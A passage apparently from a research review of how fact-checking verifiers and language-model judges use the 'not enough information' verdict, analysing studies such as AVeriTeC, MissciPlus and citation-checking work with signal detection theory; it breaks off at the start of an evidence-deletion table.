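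Akhtar and colleagues also ran a human evaluation that avoids this problem. Members of six teams and two volunteers chose verdicts based on evidence the systems had retrieved. When these readers chose NEI, the systems had answered NEI only 24% of the time, "refuted" 41% of the time and "supported" 30% of the time. When the readers chose a decisive verdict, the systems had answered NEI about 5% of the time. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about 1.2, which indicates a strong bias towards decisive verdicts. Akhtar and colleagues advise caution because the sample is small. Judging by the percentages, it includes only about 37 NEI cases.

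The competition gave teams little reason to look for NEI cases. Only 4.2% of the claims had that label and 71.9% were refuted, and some teams removed the NEI and conflicting labels from their systems' options altogether. Signal detection theory shows how strong this incentive is. The threshold that gives the highest accuracy is

c = ln(share of decisive cases / share of NEI cases) / d′

if the verifier always gets the direction right when it decides. For the verifier with a d′ of 1.81, that comes to ln(0.958/0.042)/1.81, or about 1.7. At that threshold it would recognise only about a fifth of NEI cases, and anyone tuning it for accuracy would be right to leave it there. A low NEI score in such a competition can therefore come from good tuning as well as from poor reading.

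### Judges that decide when they could decline

The competition's systems also had to search for evidence, so their errors mix poor retrieval with poor judgement. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, instead gives language-model judges the annotators' own evidence for 285 AVeriTeC claims, of which 150 are labelled conflicting, 35 NEI, and 100 either supported or refuted. The judges can return any of the four verdicts, and Xu counts how often they answer "supported" or "refuted" on claims that should get neither.

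One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of three models, voting by majority, answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, although the label is "conflicting".

The table gives the share of claims on which each judge was wrongly decisive. Xu's main prompt describes the conflicting label in detail, forbids the judge from reducing a mixed case to one direction, and includes three worked examples, all with the answer "conflicting". The neutral prompt names the four labels and briefly explains each.

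| Judge | NEI claims, main prompt | Conflicting claims, main prompt | Conflicting claims, neutral prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Panel of three older models | 17% | 19% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9% | 29% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% | 30% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29% | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20% | 21% | 59% |

The NEI figures are imprecise because they are based on only 35 claims. GPT-5.6 Terra's 9%, for example, could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. On a second dataset, built by Xu from pairs of Wikipedia revisions, the same four judges wrongly gave a definite verdict on 38% to 48% of 50 NEI cases.

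Xu concludes that judges under-use the verdicts that decline to take a side. Results under the neutral prompt support this for conflicting evidence, where every judge picked a side on about six claims in ten. Under the main prompt, however, the panel erred in both directions, and its overall figures imply that it withheld a decisive verdict on about 21 of the 100 decisive claims. If NEI and "conflicting" count as one response, the panel's d′ is about 1.7 and its c is very close to 0, which means almost no lean. The neutral-prompt experiment measured only conflicting claims, so it doesn't show how judges would treat NEI claims under that prompt.

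The judges could often identify the evidence against their own verdicts. In a fresh conversation that did not mention verdicts, Xu asked whether the evidence both supported and refuted the claim. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45, and both quoted a passage for each side. The judges rarely reported such a conflict on the NEI claims. So at least some of the wrongly decisive verdicts did not come from misreading the evidence, although answering a direct question about conflict is easier than spotting one unprompted.

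Some of the labels may be debatable. When two reviewers independently sorted 20 claims for a planned audit, they agreed on only 10. Xu did not complete the audit and presents all the rates as agreement with the dataset's labels, not as confirmed mistakes.

### A pipeline that discarded its neutral scores

An error can also come from the arithmetic applied after a model reads the evidence. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, compared a classifier with three small language models on 2,035 scientific claims. All four read the same five retrieved sentences for each claim. The classifier was a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. It correctly labelled only 47 of the 1,025 "not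 enough information" (NEI) claims, a recall of 0.05.

The classifier read one sentence at a time and gave three probabilities for each. The program then weighted the entailment and contradiction probabilities by the sentence's relevance to the claim and added each up over the five sentences. Finally, it calculated support's share of the two totals:

P(support) = S(entailment) / [S(entailment) + S(contradiction)]

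The program's formula left out the neutral probability. It answered "support" if entailment made up at least 0.52 of the non-neutral probability, "contradict" if entailment made up 0.48 or less, and NEI only in between. For one NEI claim, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, but entailment made up 0.551 of the remaining 3%, so the program answered "support".

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues left out the neutral scores deliberately, so that four irrelevant sentences could not outvote one that settles a claim. That is a reasonable worry when most retrieved text is merely related. But they chose the formula and the threshold on 166 development claims, none of them NEI, and counted every NEI answer as an error, so their test could not reveal the fault. For 61.5% of the 978 NEI claims that the program got wrong, more than 90% of the weighted probability was neutral, so the classifier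 had usually rated the sentences as inconclusive.

The language models read all five sentences together and behaved very differently. The measures in the last two columns are calculated from the published counts and rates.

| Verifier | NEI recall | False NEI rate | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa pipeline | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.26 | 2.1 | −0.4 |
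| Qwen3 8B | 0.96 | 0.31 | 2.2 | −0.6 |

Given the same sentences and prompt, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 leaned towards NEI, while Mistral hardly did. Qwen3 had clearly the highest NEI recall, but that measure alone overstates how well it did, because it also answered NEI on about a third of the claims that the evidence settled.

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tried to reduce wrong verdicts by accepting "support" or "contradict" only when the classifier and a language model agreed, and answering NEI otherwise. For Qwen3, this rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 right ones, and the false NEI rate rose from 31% to about 46%. A component with an extreme bias towards decisive verdicts made the whole system more sceptical because the rule turned every disagreement into NEI.

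All the NEI claims in the dataset come from CliniFact, a collection of claims about clinical research, while all the contradicted claims come from SciFact. The d′ values may therefore partly reflect differences in style or difficulty between the two collections.

### A larger model that answers NEI more often

The best evidence for sceptical bias among these studies comes from an experiment on whether extra computation improves verdicts. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave four models the annotators' evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with passages written for other claims. The sample had 105 supported claims, 105 refuted, 45 NEI and 45 conflicting.

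Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims, while the 27-billion version was right on only 156. The larger model's decisive verdicts were slightly more accurate, at 81% against 75%, but it answered "not enough information" (NEI) on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller one. It got 38 of the 45 NEI claims right, against 33 for the smaller model, but it also wrongly answered NEI on 59 of the 105 supported claims.

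| Judge | NEI recall | NEI rate on all other claims | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.73 | 0.24 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.84 | 0.44 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 0.93 | 0.69 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The differences in d′ are too small to mean much with only 45 NEI claims, but the differences in c are larger. The "other claims" include the conflicting ones, on which an NEI answer is wrong but not sceptical in quite the same sense. But however many of each judge's NEI answers were on conflicting claims, the published totals imply that the 27B judge answered NEI on at least 33% of the supported and refuted claims and the 9B judge on at most 29%.

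Whether this is a bias depends on the standard of proof. One claim is that two named men who threw bacon at a mosque were sentenced to eight months in jail. The evidence describes the attack and the sentences but doesn't name the men. The 9B judge called this a minor gap and answered "supported", which is the reference label. The 27B judge answered NEI because nothing linked the names to the event. The prompt allows "supported" only when passages establish the whole claim, so the 27B judge followed its instructions closely, but its answer counts as wrong against the annotators' label. Pavlíček and colleagues also developed the prompt with the 9B model, ran compressed versions of all the models, and turned off step-by-step reasoning, so the result doesn't show that larger models are generally more sceptical.

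They also repeated the test with the annotators' evidence removed, leaving only passages written for other claims on similar subjects in each packet. A judge should then nearly always answer NEI, but the 9B judge still gave a decisive verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge did so on 21. Of these verdicts, 27 of the 43 and 17 of the 21 matched the reference label, so the judges were not guessing at random. They may have drawn on parametric knowledge, or some of the passages may have been relevant. The 27B judge was more reluctant than the 9B judge to give a decisive verdict both with and without the evidence, as expected from a shifted threshold.

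The study also tried a procedure in which two models quote passages for or against the claim, an auditor model decides what each quotation establishes without being told which side it was meant to help, and a program derives the verdict. The outcome depended largely on how readily the auditor accepted findings. When the 9B model proposed the quotations, a 9B auditor accepted 106 supporting findings, while a 27B auditor accepted only 68.

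The multi-role procedure made both kinds of error. With the real evidence removed, the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals was paired with a passage about a prank website called React 365, which shared only the number with the claim. Both proposers quoted the passage against the claim, the 9B auditor accepted it, and the program answered "refuted". Both single judges answered NEI. In another case, three figures between 8.2% and 10.9% clearly refuted a claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. Three single judges answered "refuted", but none of the six versions of the multi-role procedure gave a verdict. In one version, the auditor accepted the refutation, but a rule in the program blocked it because the claim did not state a period for the comparison.

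### What decides the direction of the error

Models given identical evidence and instructions can be biased in different directions, and bias also varies within a model family. Qwen3 8B clearly favoured NEI on scientific claims, while Qwen 3.5 9B showed no bias in either direction on AVeriTeC claims. Several of the shared-task systems that often gave a verdict without enough evidence also ran on Qwen models.

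The prompt can matter more. Under Xu's main prompt, the four newer judges wrongly picked a side on between 21% and 48% of conflicting claims. Under the neutral prompt, all four did so on about 60%, within about five points of one another. The program around the model can also override its reading in either direction, as the missing neutral scores and the rule about Kenya's GDP both did. Scoring affects how often systems answer NEI too, because developers who want high accuracy on data with few NEI cases have reason to set their systems to give that answer rarely. Xu suggests that training may similarly encourage models to guess, by rewarding a lucky guess more than an admission of uncertainty, but does not test this.

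Systems from different studies can't be reliably ranked by their values of c. Unlike accuracy and precision, c does not depend directly on how common NEI cases are, but it does depend on whether the annotators and the prompt draw the line between NEI and a decisive verdict in the same place. NEI cases also differ in difficulty. The 9B judge of Pavlíček and colleagues answered NEI on 86% of packets of passages from other claims, but on only 73% of the claims that annotators had labelled NEI, where the evidence was about the claim itself.

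The choice of hosting service can also change a model's verdicts. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and claims, and the verdicts differed on 22% of the claims. On conflicting claims, 28 verdicts changed from decisive to "conflicting" and 5 changed the other way. Small differences in c between studies could come from the hosting service alone.

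## How verdicts change with the kind of passage: the misrepresented-studies experiment

How often a verifier answers NEI depends on the passage it reads, as well as on the model, the prompt and the scoring. Measuring the effect of the passage requires keeping the claim and its source the same and changing only the part of the source that the verifier sees. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) does this with false health claims that cite real studies. Its dataset, MissciPlus, has 84 test claims and 510 passages from the cited studies. Annotators recorded whether each passage is the basis of the claim, exposes a gap in the reasoning, does both or does neither.

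### Rebuilding the argument behind a false claim

The claims come from *Missci* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024), an earlier dataset built from 527 articles on HealthFeedback, a site that reviews health claims with the help of scientists. Annotators went through 8,695 links in these articles and found 208 that led to a study the claim misrepresented. They reconstructed the faulty argument in 184 cases.

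Each argument has one accurate premise, which is something the study really reported, and at least one fallacious premise, which a reader has to add to reach the claim. If P is the accurate premise, F the set of fallacious premises and c the claim, then:

- P does not support c
- P and F together support c

One claim is that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The accurate premise comes from a 2005 study, which found that chloroquine reduced infection with a coronavirus. The claim also requires three assumptions that the study doesn't establish: that results in cell cultures hold in people, that hydroxychloroquine has the same effect as chloroquine, and that the virus behind COVID-19 behaves like SARS-CoV-1, the virus in the study. A passage that mentions the cell cultures therefore undermines the claim without showing that the drug fails, which makes it an undercutting defeater in Pollock's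 sense.

Arguments in Missci have 2.4 such gaps on average. In some cases the study comes close to refuting the claim. For example, one claim is that RNA vaccines can harm blood vessels through the spike proteins they cause the body to make, but the study it relies on concluded that vaccination could protect against such harm. NEI is therefore the right verdict on many of these claims, but not all.

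Identifying the gaps is partly a matter of judgement. Glockner and colleagues found that individual annotators had identified, on average, 72.5% of the gaps in the final version. Annotators also disagreed about how to classify a gap. If a claim about vaccines is based on a study of the virus's spike protein, the fault could be an ambiguous use of "spike protein" or an assumption that the virus's protein and the vaccine's behave alike.

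### Four kinds of passage from one study

Missci describes each study in short paraphrases, based on the fact-checkers' articles, that make the gaps easy to see. A paraphrase for the hydroxychloroquine claim states that the study used cell cultures. The study itself describes infecting "Vero E6 cells" and adding various concentrations of chloroquine, so a reader has to know that these are laboratory cells.

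For MissciPlus, Glockner and colleagues went back to the original text of 100 openly available studies. They used a model that scores how much scientific information two texts share to select at least six promising passages per claim, where possible. Two master's students in biology then decided which paraphrases each passage conveyed. A passage is the basis of the claim if it conveys the accurate premise, and it exposes a gap if it conveys a paraphrase about that gap. In the chloroquine study, a single passage is the basis of the claim and also exposes all three gaps.

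Passages marked "neither" still come from the cited study, and most are in the dataset because they scored well for shared information. They are therefore related evidence, probably closer to the claim than the study's average passage. Some may expose a gap that HealthFeedback did not mention.

The annotators could not match 28% of the paraphrases about gaps to any single passage, and nearly half of those describe something missing from the study. For example, one describes a mask study with no unmasked group. Researchers have little reason to mention a control group they never had, so a verifier that reads one passage at a time cannot find this gap.

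### Fine-tuned verifiers and the rule that combines their verdicts

Glockner and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, the Microsoft model family also used in the pipeline that discarded its neutral scores, on SciFact, HealthVer, CovidFact and all three together. Each verifier judged every passage separately, and a rule then combined its verdicts into one for the claim:

- "Supported" if it judged at least one passage supporting and none refuting
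- "Refuted" if it judged at least one passage refuting and none supporting
- "Mixed" if it judged some supporting and others refuting
- NEI only if it answered NEI on every passage

The table shows the percentage of the 84 false claims that received each verdict, along with each verifier's accuracy on its own dataset's test data. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| Training data | Accuracy on own data | Supported | NEI | Mixed | Refuted |
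|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SciFact | 88.9 | 55.5 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 4.5 |
| All three | 84.1 | 48.8 | 12.1 | 27.1 | 11.9 |
| HealthVer | 82.1 | 39.0 | 13.8 | 27.1 | 20.0 |
| CovidFact | 90.7 | 36.9 | – | 51.0 | 12.1 |

Glockner and colleagues counted every verdict except "supported" as a correct rejection. Even by this lenient standard, the verifiers accepted between 37% and 56% of the false claims. The three verifiers that used the NEI label had an F1 of 86 to 87 for it on their own test data, so they had not simply failed to learn it.

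The combining rule makes these results look worse than the verdicts on single passages. A claim has about six passages, and one "supported" verdict outweighs five NEI verdicts. A verifier that wrongly answers "supported" on one passage in ten, independently, and NEI on the rest would support 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, of the claims. Under this rule, an undermining passage also cannot cancel a supporting one, the same problem as with the note about the swimming club's dinner. A verifier that correctly answers NEI on the passage about cell cultures will still support the claim if it accepts the passage about chloroquine.

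The CovidFact verifier accepted the fewest false claims, but it has no NEI label, so it had to answer "refuted" whenever it did not answer "supported". This made mixed results more likely. Even so, its verdicts on different passages for the same claim tended to agree. If its verdicts on six passages per claim had been independent, it would have had to support 85% of all passages to support all six for 37% of claims, but support only 30% of them to refute all six for 12% of claims. These rates are incompatible, so the verdicts were not independent. The wording of the claim may have influenced them, or passages from the same study may be alike.

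### "Supported" on the basis, NEI on the gap

On passages that stated only the basis of the claim, the verifiers mostly answered "supported". Their verdicts barely changed when the passage also exposed a gap. On passages that exposed a gap without stating the basis, the verdicts shifted towards "not enough information" and looked much like those on passages marked "neither".

Verdicts therefore depended much more on whether a passage contained the basis than on whether it exposed a gap. The clearest errors are "supported" verdicts on passages that contain both, since those passages include the reason for caution as well as the finding. NEI is usually correct for a passage that only exposes a gap. Verdicts on these passages were similar to those on the "neither" passages, which Glockner and colleagues call completely unrelated, and they nevertheless take this as a sign that the verifiers did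 not detect the distortion.

They also broke down the verdicts by the kind of fallacy that a passage exposes. These are the results for the verifier trained on all three datasets, in per cent:

| Fallacy exposed by the passage | Refuted | NEI | Supported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ambiguity (one term, two meanings) | 10 | 38 | 53 |
| False equivalence (similar things treated as the same) | 12 | 37 | 51 |
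| Biased sample | 12 | 39 | 49 |
| Exclusion (contrary evidence left out) | 13 | 42 | 45 |
| Composition (a part taken for the whole) | 17 | 41 | 42 |
| Causal oversimplification | 19 | 47 | 33 |
| Hasty generalisation (too few cases) | 7 | 60 | 33 |
| False dilemma (only two options considered) | 20 | 49 | 31 |
| Impossible expectations (imperfect treated as useless) | 11 | 60 | 29 |

The verifier seldom answered "refuted" on any class. It answered "supported" most often on ambiguity and false equivalence, perhaps because a passage about a very similar drug or protein shares so many words with the claim. But the figures include passages that also state the basis, which may be more common in some classes than in others, and some classes have few passages.

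The training data made a bigger difference for some fallacies. On passages that expose a fallacy of composition, such as generalising from cell cultures to people, the SciFact verifier answered "supported" 64% of the time and NEI 33%. The HealthVer verifier answered "supported" 21% of the time and NEI 60%. HealthVer has many NEI examples with closely related text, which may have made its verifier more cautious, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

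A working system would have to find the undermining passages as well as judge them. Glockner and colleagues gave search programs the claim and a passage stating its basis. The best program, which compares embeddings, ranked an undermining passage first in 65% of cases, while the fine-tuned verifiers did so in 33% to 46% when used as search programs. Much of the embedding program's success came from passages that both state the basis and expose a gap. These resemble a query that already contains the basis, so the program could rank them highly without detecting what was wrong with the claim.

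### Language models with and without the study

Glockner and colleagues also tested four language models from 2023 and 2024. They first asked for a verdict with no evidence, to test the models' parametric knowledge. They then supplied all the relevant passages together and asked whether the claim was correct based on the study. For comparison, they did the same with 100 true claims, 50 each from HealthVer and CovidFact. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

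| Model | Evidence | False claims: "true" | "False" | NEI | True claims: "true" | "False" | NEI |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | None | 3.6 | 68.3 | 27.8 | 49.7 | 6.7 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | Passages | 27.4 | 34.1 | 38.5 | 55.0 | 4.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 1.6 | 50.4 | 48.0 | 47.3 | 6.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Passages | 38.9 | 31.7 | 29.0 | 78.0 | 5.3 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 8.3 | 88.9 | 2.4 | 68.7 | 26.0 | 3.0 |
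| Llama 3 8B | Passages | 44.4 | 53.2 | 2.4 | 80.3 | 16.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 29.7 | 69.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Passages | 23.8 | 61.5 | 12.7 | 58.7 | 29.7 | 10.7 |

In the remaining cases, the model gave no verdict. When it was given passages, this happened on at most 2% of claims. Without passages, GPT-4 gave no verdict on 7.3% of true claims. Llama 3 did so most often when prompted to write a fact-checking article, on 22.3% of true claims and 10.7% of false ones.

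Asking for an article also made GPT-4 more likely to answer "false". It gave that answer for 85.3% of false claims and 23.0% of true ones. Fact-checkers mostly write about falsehoods, so the article format suggests a verdict of "false". Llama 2's perfect record on false claims is also misleading, because it rejected more than two-thirds of the true ones.

Every model judged the false claim "true" more often when given real passages from the cited study. GPT-4's "false" verdicts fell by 34 points, and most of the net shift was to "true" (up 24) rather than NEI (up 11). GPT-3.5 answered NEI less often with passages than without. Some loss of "false" verdicts is excusable, because the prompt with passages asked about the study and following it meant ignoring prior knowledge, but the study doesn't justify a "true" verdict.

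The passages also made a "true" verdict much less informative. Without passages, GPT-4 was about 14 times as likely to call a true claim true as to call a false one true (49.7% vs. 3.6%). With them, it was only about twice as likely (55.0% vs. 27.4%). The first ratio probably overstates the model's ability, because HealthFeedback's articles on these claims were public and could have been in its training data.

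### How little GPT-4's NEI says about truth

The same calculation shows how much a reader can learn about a claim's truth from an NEI verdict. For GPT-4 with passages, the likelihood ratio is:

P(NEI if the claim is false) / P(NEI if the claim is true) = 0.385 / 0.410 ≈ 0.94

After an NEI verdict, a reader who started with even odds that the claim is false should revise them to 0.94:1, a probability of about 48%. With so few claims, the ratio could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 1.3, so the data don't show that an NEI verdict makes a claim more or less likely to be false. GPT-4's "false" verdict is much more informative, with a ratio of 34.1/4.0, or about 8.5.

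An NEI verdict should show whether the evidence is sufficient, even if it doesn't show whether the claim is true. GPT-4's NEI verdicts did not separate sufficient from insufficient evidence in this experiment. It answered NEI on 41.0% of the true claims, although the source datasets label the accompanying passages as supporting. If those labels are right, the 41.0% is a false NEI rate and indicates a sceptical bias. With the same prompt, GPT-4 also accepted 27.4% of the false claims.

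The comparison is rough because the true claims come from other datasets and have one passage each, whereas the false ones have about six. HealthVer also counts partial support as "supports", so some of the 41.0% may reflect GPT-4's stricter reading.

### Newer models on the same 84 claims

Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, repeated the test with newer models. They used a short prompt adapted from MissciPlus and a detailed one of their own, and gave the models either the selected passages or the full study. They did not test Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the short prompt. Each cell gives the percentages of false claims that the model judged correct, incorrect and NEI, in that order.

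| Model | No evidence | Passages, short prompt | Passages, detailed prompt | Full study, short prompt | Full study, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8 / 85 / 8 | 19 / 42 / 38 | 19 / 69 / 12 | 21 / 33 / 47 | 16 / 75 / 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 / 77 / 10 | 49 / 35 / 17 | 27 / 48 / 22 | 32 / 20 / 46 | 39 / 45 / 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 / 79 / 11 | – | 18 / 67 / 13 | – | 15 / 76 / 7 |
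| Qwen3-32B | 5 / 82 / 8 | 28 / 32 / 40 | 20 / 77 / 3 | 31 / 40 / 30 | 24 / 73 / 3 |

All four models still accepted more false claims with the study than without it. With passages and the short prompt, GPT-5 accepted fewer false claims than GPT-4, but their NEI rates were almost the same (38.1% and 38.5%).

The detailed prompt defines "incorrect" to include any claim that misrepresents the study, which had a large effect on NEI rates. Given the same passages, GPT-5's NEI rate fell from 38% to 12% and its "incorrect" rate rose from 42% to 69%, while the share of claims it accepted stayed at 19%. Qwen3 changed in a similar way, but Claude Opus 4.7 accepted far fewer claims under the detailed prompt and answered NEI slightly more often.

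The new definition may not be the only cause. The detailed prompt also instructs the model to look for parts of the study that the claim has "distorted or exaggerated", which hints at the answer. Every claim in the test is false, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would score 100%. Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding true claims. They also tried ten false claims from 2025 and 2026, which the models are less likely to have seen in training. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each rejected seven of these and Qwen3 rejected eight, but ten claims are too few to rule out that memory affected the results.

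Models sometimes reached the correct verdict without giving the fact-checkers' reasons. With the full study and the detailed prompt, GPT-5 rejected about three-quarters of the claims, but its explanation matched part of HealthFeedback's reasoning on only 32% of them. Many of its other reasons were sound, according to a check against the study and a panel of language models that included GPT-5. Ghafoor and colleagues analysed only explanations for "incorrect" verdicts, so their results don't show what the models had detected when they answered NEI.

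Fabricated evidence can also mislead a model. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy at recognising real misinformation fell from 96.0% to 63.6% after one round of such evidence. A model that believes it may be reasoning correctly from false premises. Checking that the evidence is genuine would not help with MissciPlus, where the premises are true but the inference fails.

### The same problem in scholarly citations

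Research papers also often misrepresent the studies they cite. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites one audit that found about 19% of citations in psychology journals were not fully accurate, and another that found 25% in leading science journals.

Citation-checking software checks whether a source backs a statement, so it can report a misrepresentation without deciding whether the statement is true. In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts label 1,444 citations. The label "peripheral" meant that the source covered a related topic but never discussed the proposition, a case that a fact-checking dataset would normally label NEI. For their classifiers, He, Wu and colleagues merged "peripheral" with "contradicted" and two other categories into "major error". Huang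 and colleagues similarly count a partly substantiated citation as a contradiction. These labels suit an editor, who needs to know that a citation is faulty, but a verifier trained on them would learn to answer "refuted" where AVeriTeC's annotators would choose NEI.

Current models can be good at this kind of check when it is their only task. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) asked models whether earlier work had already answered a research question. They often described a cited paper as nearly answering it when several key parts differed. On constructed questions, GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model and Anthropic's Sonnet made 138 such overstatements. When they checked the papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 120 of the 138 and kept 230 of 245 accurate descriptions.

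The kind of paper also affected the models' ordinary answers. Zyskind replaced the most similar paper, which left part of the question open, with one that shared only the topic. Across six models, the share of answers that hedged about whether the question was still open fell from 61% to 33%. When asked for a plain yes or no, the models judged the questions open at least 91% of the time with either paper.

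## Does an NEI verdict show that the model missed the mismatch?

In the MissciPlus experiment, fine-tuned verifiers gave similar verdicts on passages that only exposed a gap in a false claim's reasoning and on passages with no marked role. Glockner and colleagues take this as a sign that the verifiers were unaware of the distortion. Their argument runs:

- If a model noticed that a passage undermines a claim, it would treat that passage differently from one with no bearing on the claim.
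- The model's verdicts on the two kinds of passage are alike.
- Therefore, the model did not notice.

To "notice" a gap here means only that the gap affects the model's processing in a way that depends on the claim. A model that reacts the same way to the words "cell cultures" whatever the claim is has not noticed a gap. The weakness of the argument is that a model can process two passages differently and still give them the same verdict, which is sometimes correct.

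### Why similar verdicts prove little

NEI is the right verdict on both the Larkby dinner note and the sentence about tides when a verifier reads each one alone. Someone who saw at once why the dinner matters would therefore give the same two verdicts as someone who didn't.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a verifier that notices a gap answers NEI on 60% of passages that only expose one, and a verifier that misses it gives that answer on 55%. If the two were equally likely beforehand, an NEI verdict raises the probability that the verifier noticed the gap from 50% to about 52%. The verdict is therefore very weak evidence, and it counts slightly against a miss.

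The fine-tuned verifiers also had no guarantee of the claim's source. They read one passage at a time, and their input did not indicate that the claim was based on this study.

The available labels also make an NEI verdict hard to interpret, because none of "supported", "refuted" and NEI means that a claim misrepresents its source. When Ghafoor and colleagues defined "incorrect" to include misrepresentation, GPT-5 answered NEI far less often. It may have identified many of the distortions under the short prompt but had no label for them, or it may have found them only because the new prompt told it to look for them.

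A more suitable label helps only if models use it. The judge models Xu tested had a label for conflicting evidence but still often judged the claim supported or refuted. Xu also wrote a prompt that makes a judge split the claim into parts and mark each as supported, refuted, insufficient or mixed. These labels would show which part lacks support, though not necessarily why.

Sometimes the NEI comes from another part of the system rather than from the model judging the claim. In the system of Pavlíček and colleagues, a program changes "supported" to NEI if the judge doesn't report that the evidence covers the claim's assertions. For claims with words such as "said" or "announced", a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish who said what and when, and it can change a decisive verdict to NEI.

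Finally, similar averages can hide different responses. Suppose a classifier reads a passage that exposes a gap and gives "supported" a probability of 5%, "refuted" 40% and NEI 55%. On an unrelated passage, it gives 20%, 5% and 75%. Both verdicts are NEI, but the first passage counted much more heavily against the claim. As Glockner and colleagues point out, an undermining passage can also lend a claim some support, for example by reporting a positive result from a small sample. Gaps may therefore move some verdicts towards "supported" and others towards "refuted", in which case the average may barely change.

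### False support is better evidence of a miss

The argument is much stronger for passages that state both the basis of a claim and the gap, because the verifier needs no further information about how they are connected. A verifier that used the gap should answer "supported" less often for these passages than for passages that state only the basis. The fine-tuned verifiers mostly answered "supported" with or without the gap.

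Suppose a verifier that notices the gap would still answer "supported" on 15% of these passages, and one that misses it would do so on 60%. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a "supported" verdict lowers the probability that the verifier noticed from 50% to 20%. These numbers are also invented, but the contrast with NEI doesn't depend on their exact values. A verdict is informative when the two kinds of verifier would give it at very different rates.

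False support can also have another cause. A verifier may detect that an experiment used cells and still answer "supported" because it was trained on labels with a lenient standard for support, like HealthVer's. The verdict alone doesn't show whether the verifier missed the limitation or gave it too little weight. The user gets a wrong answer in both cases, whereas NEI may be correct for a passage that only exposes a gap.

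### Asking models to find fallacies

A direct way to test whether a model detects the mismatch is to ask it what is wrong with the reasoning. Glockner and colleagues gave three language models the claims, the relevant passages and a list of fallacies. They wrote the prompt as a detective's assignment and told the model to answer "No Fallacy" if the argument was sound or had only minor faults. They counted a claim as fallacious if the model named at least one listed fallacy and did not answer "No Fallacy". For comparison, they used the same 100 true claims as in their test of verdicts.

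The last two columns apply the formulas of signal detection theory, with "fallacy" as the response of interest.

| Model | Fallacy found in false claims | Fallacy found in true claims | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.8% | 99.3% | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 87.7% | 78.3% | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 92.3% | −0.4 | −1.2 |

All three models reported fallacies in nearly all claims, true or false. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did so slightly more often for true claims than for false ones. Llama 3 did so slightly more often for false claims, but that difference could be chance. If Glockner and colleagues had tested only the false claims, the models would have appeared very good at detecting the distortions.

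Some of the true claims may have only partial support, so a few of the objections to them may be fair. The count also doesn't depend on which fallacy a model named, so even on the false claims it could include objections unrelated to the real fault.

Another of their experiments did check the content. Models read one pair of passages at a time, with instructions to state the faulty assumption, and gave up to five answers per claim. GPT-4 Turbo identified at least one of the annotated gaps for 45% of the false claims when it read the study's own text, and for 62% when it read Missci's short, plain-language paraphrases. GPT-3.5 did so for 36% and 51%, respectively. At least some failures therefore came from difficulty reading scientific prose. The scores are approximate because another model matched the answers to the annotated gaps, and it agreed with people on only about 80% of test pairs.

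These models are old, and newer ones can tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones much better on a related task. In Zyskind's experiment, models rejected most overstatements about earlier papers and kept most of the accurate descriptions, a d′ of about 2.7. They were checking their own descriptions rather than public health claims, but the result shows that models can check claims closely against a source without rejecting them indiscriminately.

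### Removing evidence

Another approach is to change the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. For their deletion experiment, Atanasova and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on each of three datasets drawn from Wikipedia: FEVER, VitaminC (which pairs claims with old and new versions of an edited sentence) and HoVer (whose claims require evidence from several articles).

They kept only claims that all three classifiers had judged correctly with the full evidence. After each deletion, they sorted the cases by how the classifiers responded and took 1,000 of each type. Three people then judged whether the remaining evidence was sufficient, using no outside knowledge. Their agreement was high (Fleiss's kappa of 0.81).

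| Classifiers' response after the deletion | Cases people judged insufficient, out of 1,000 |
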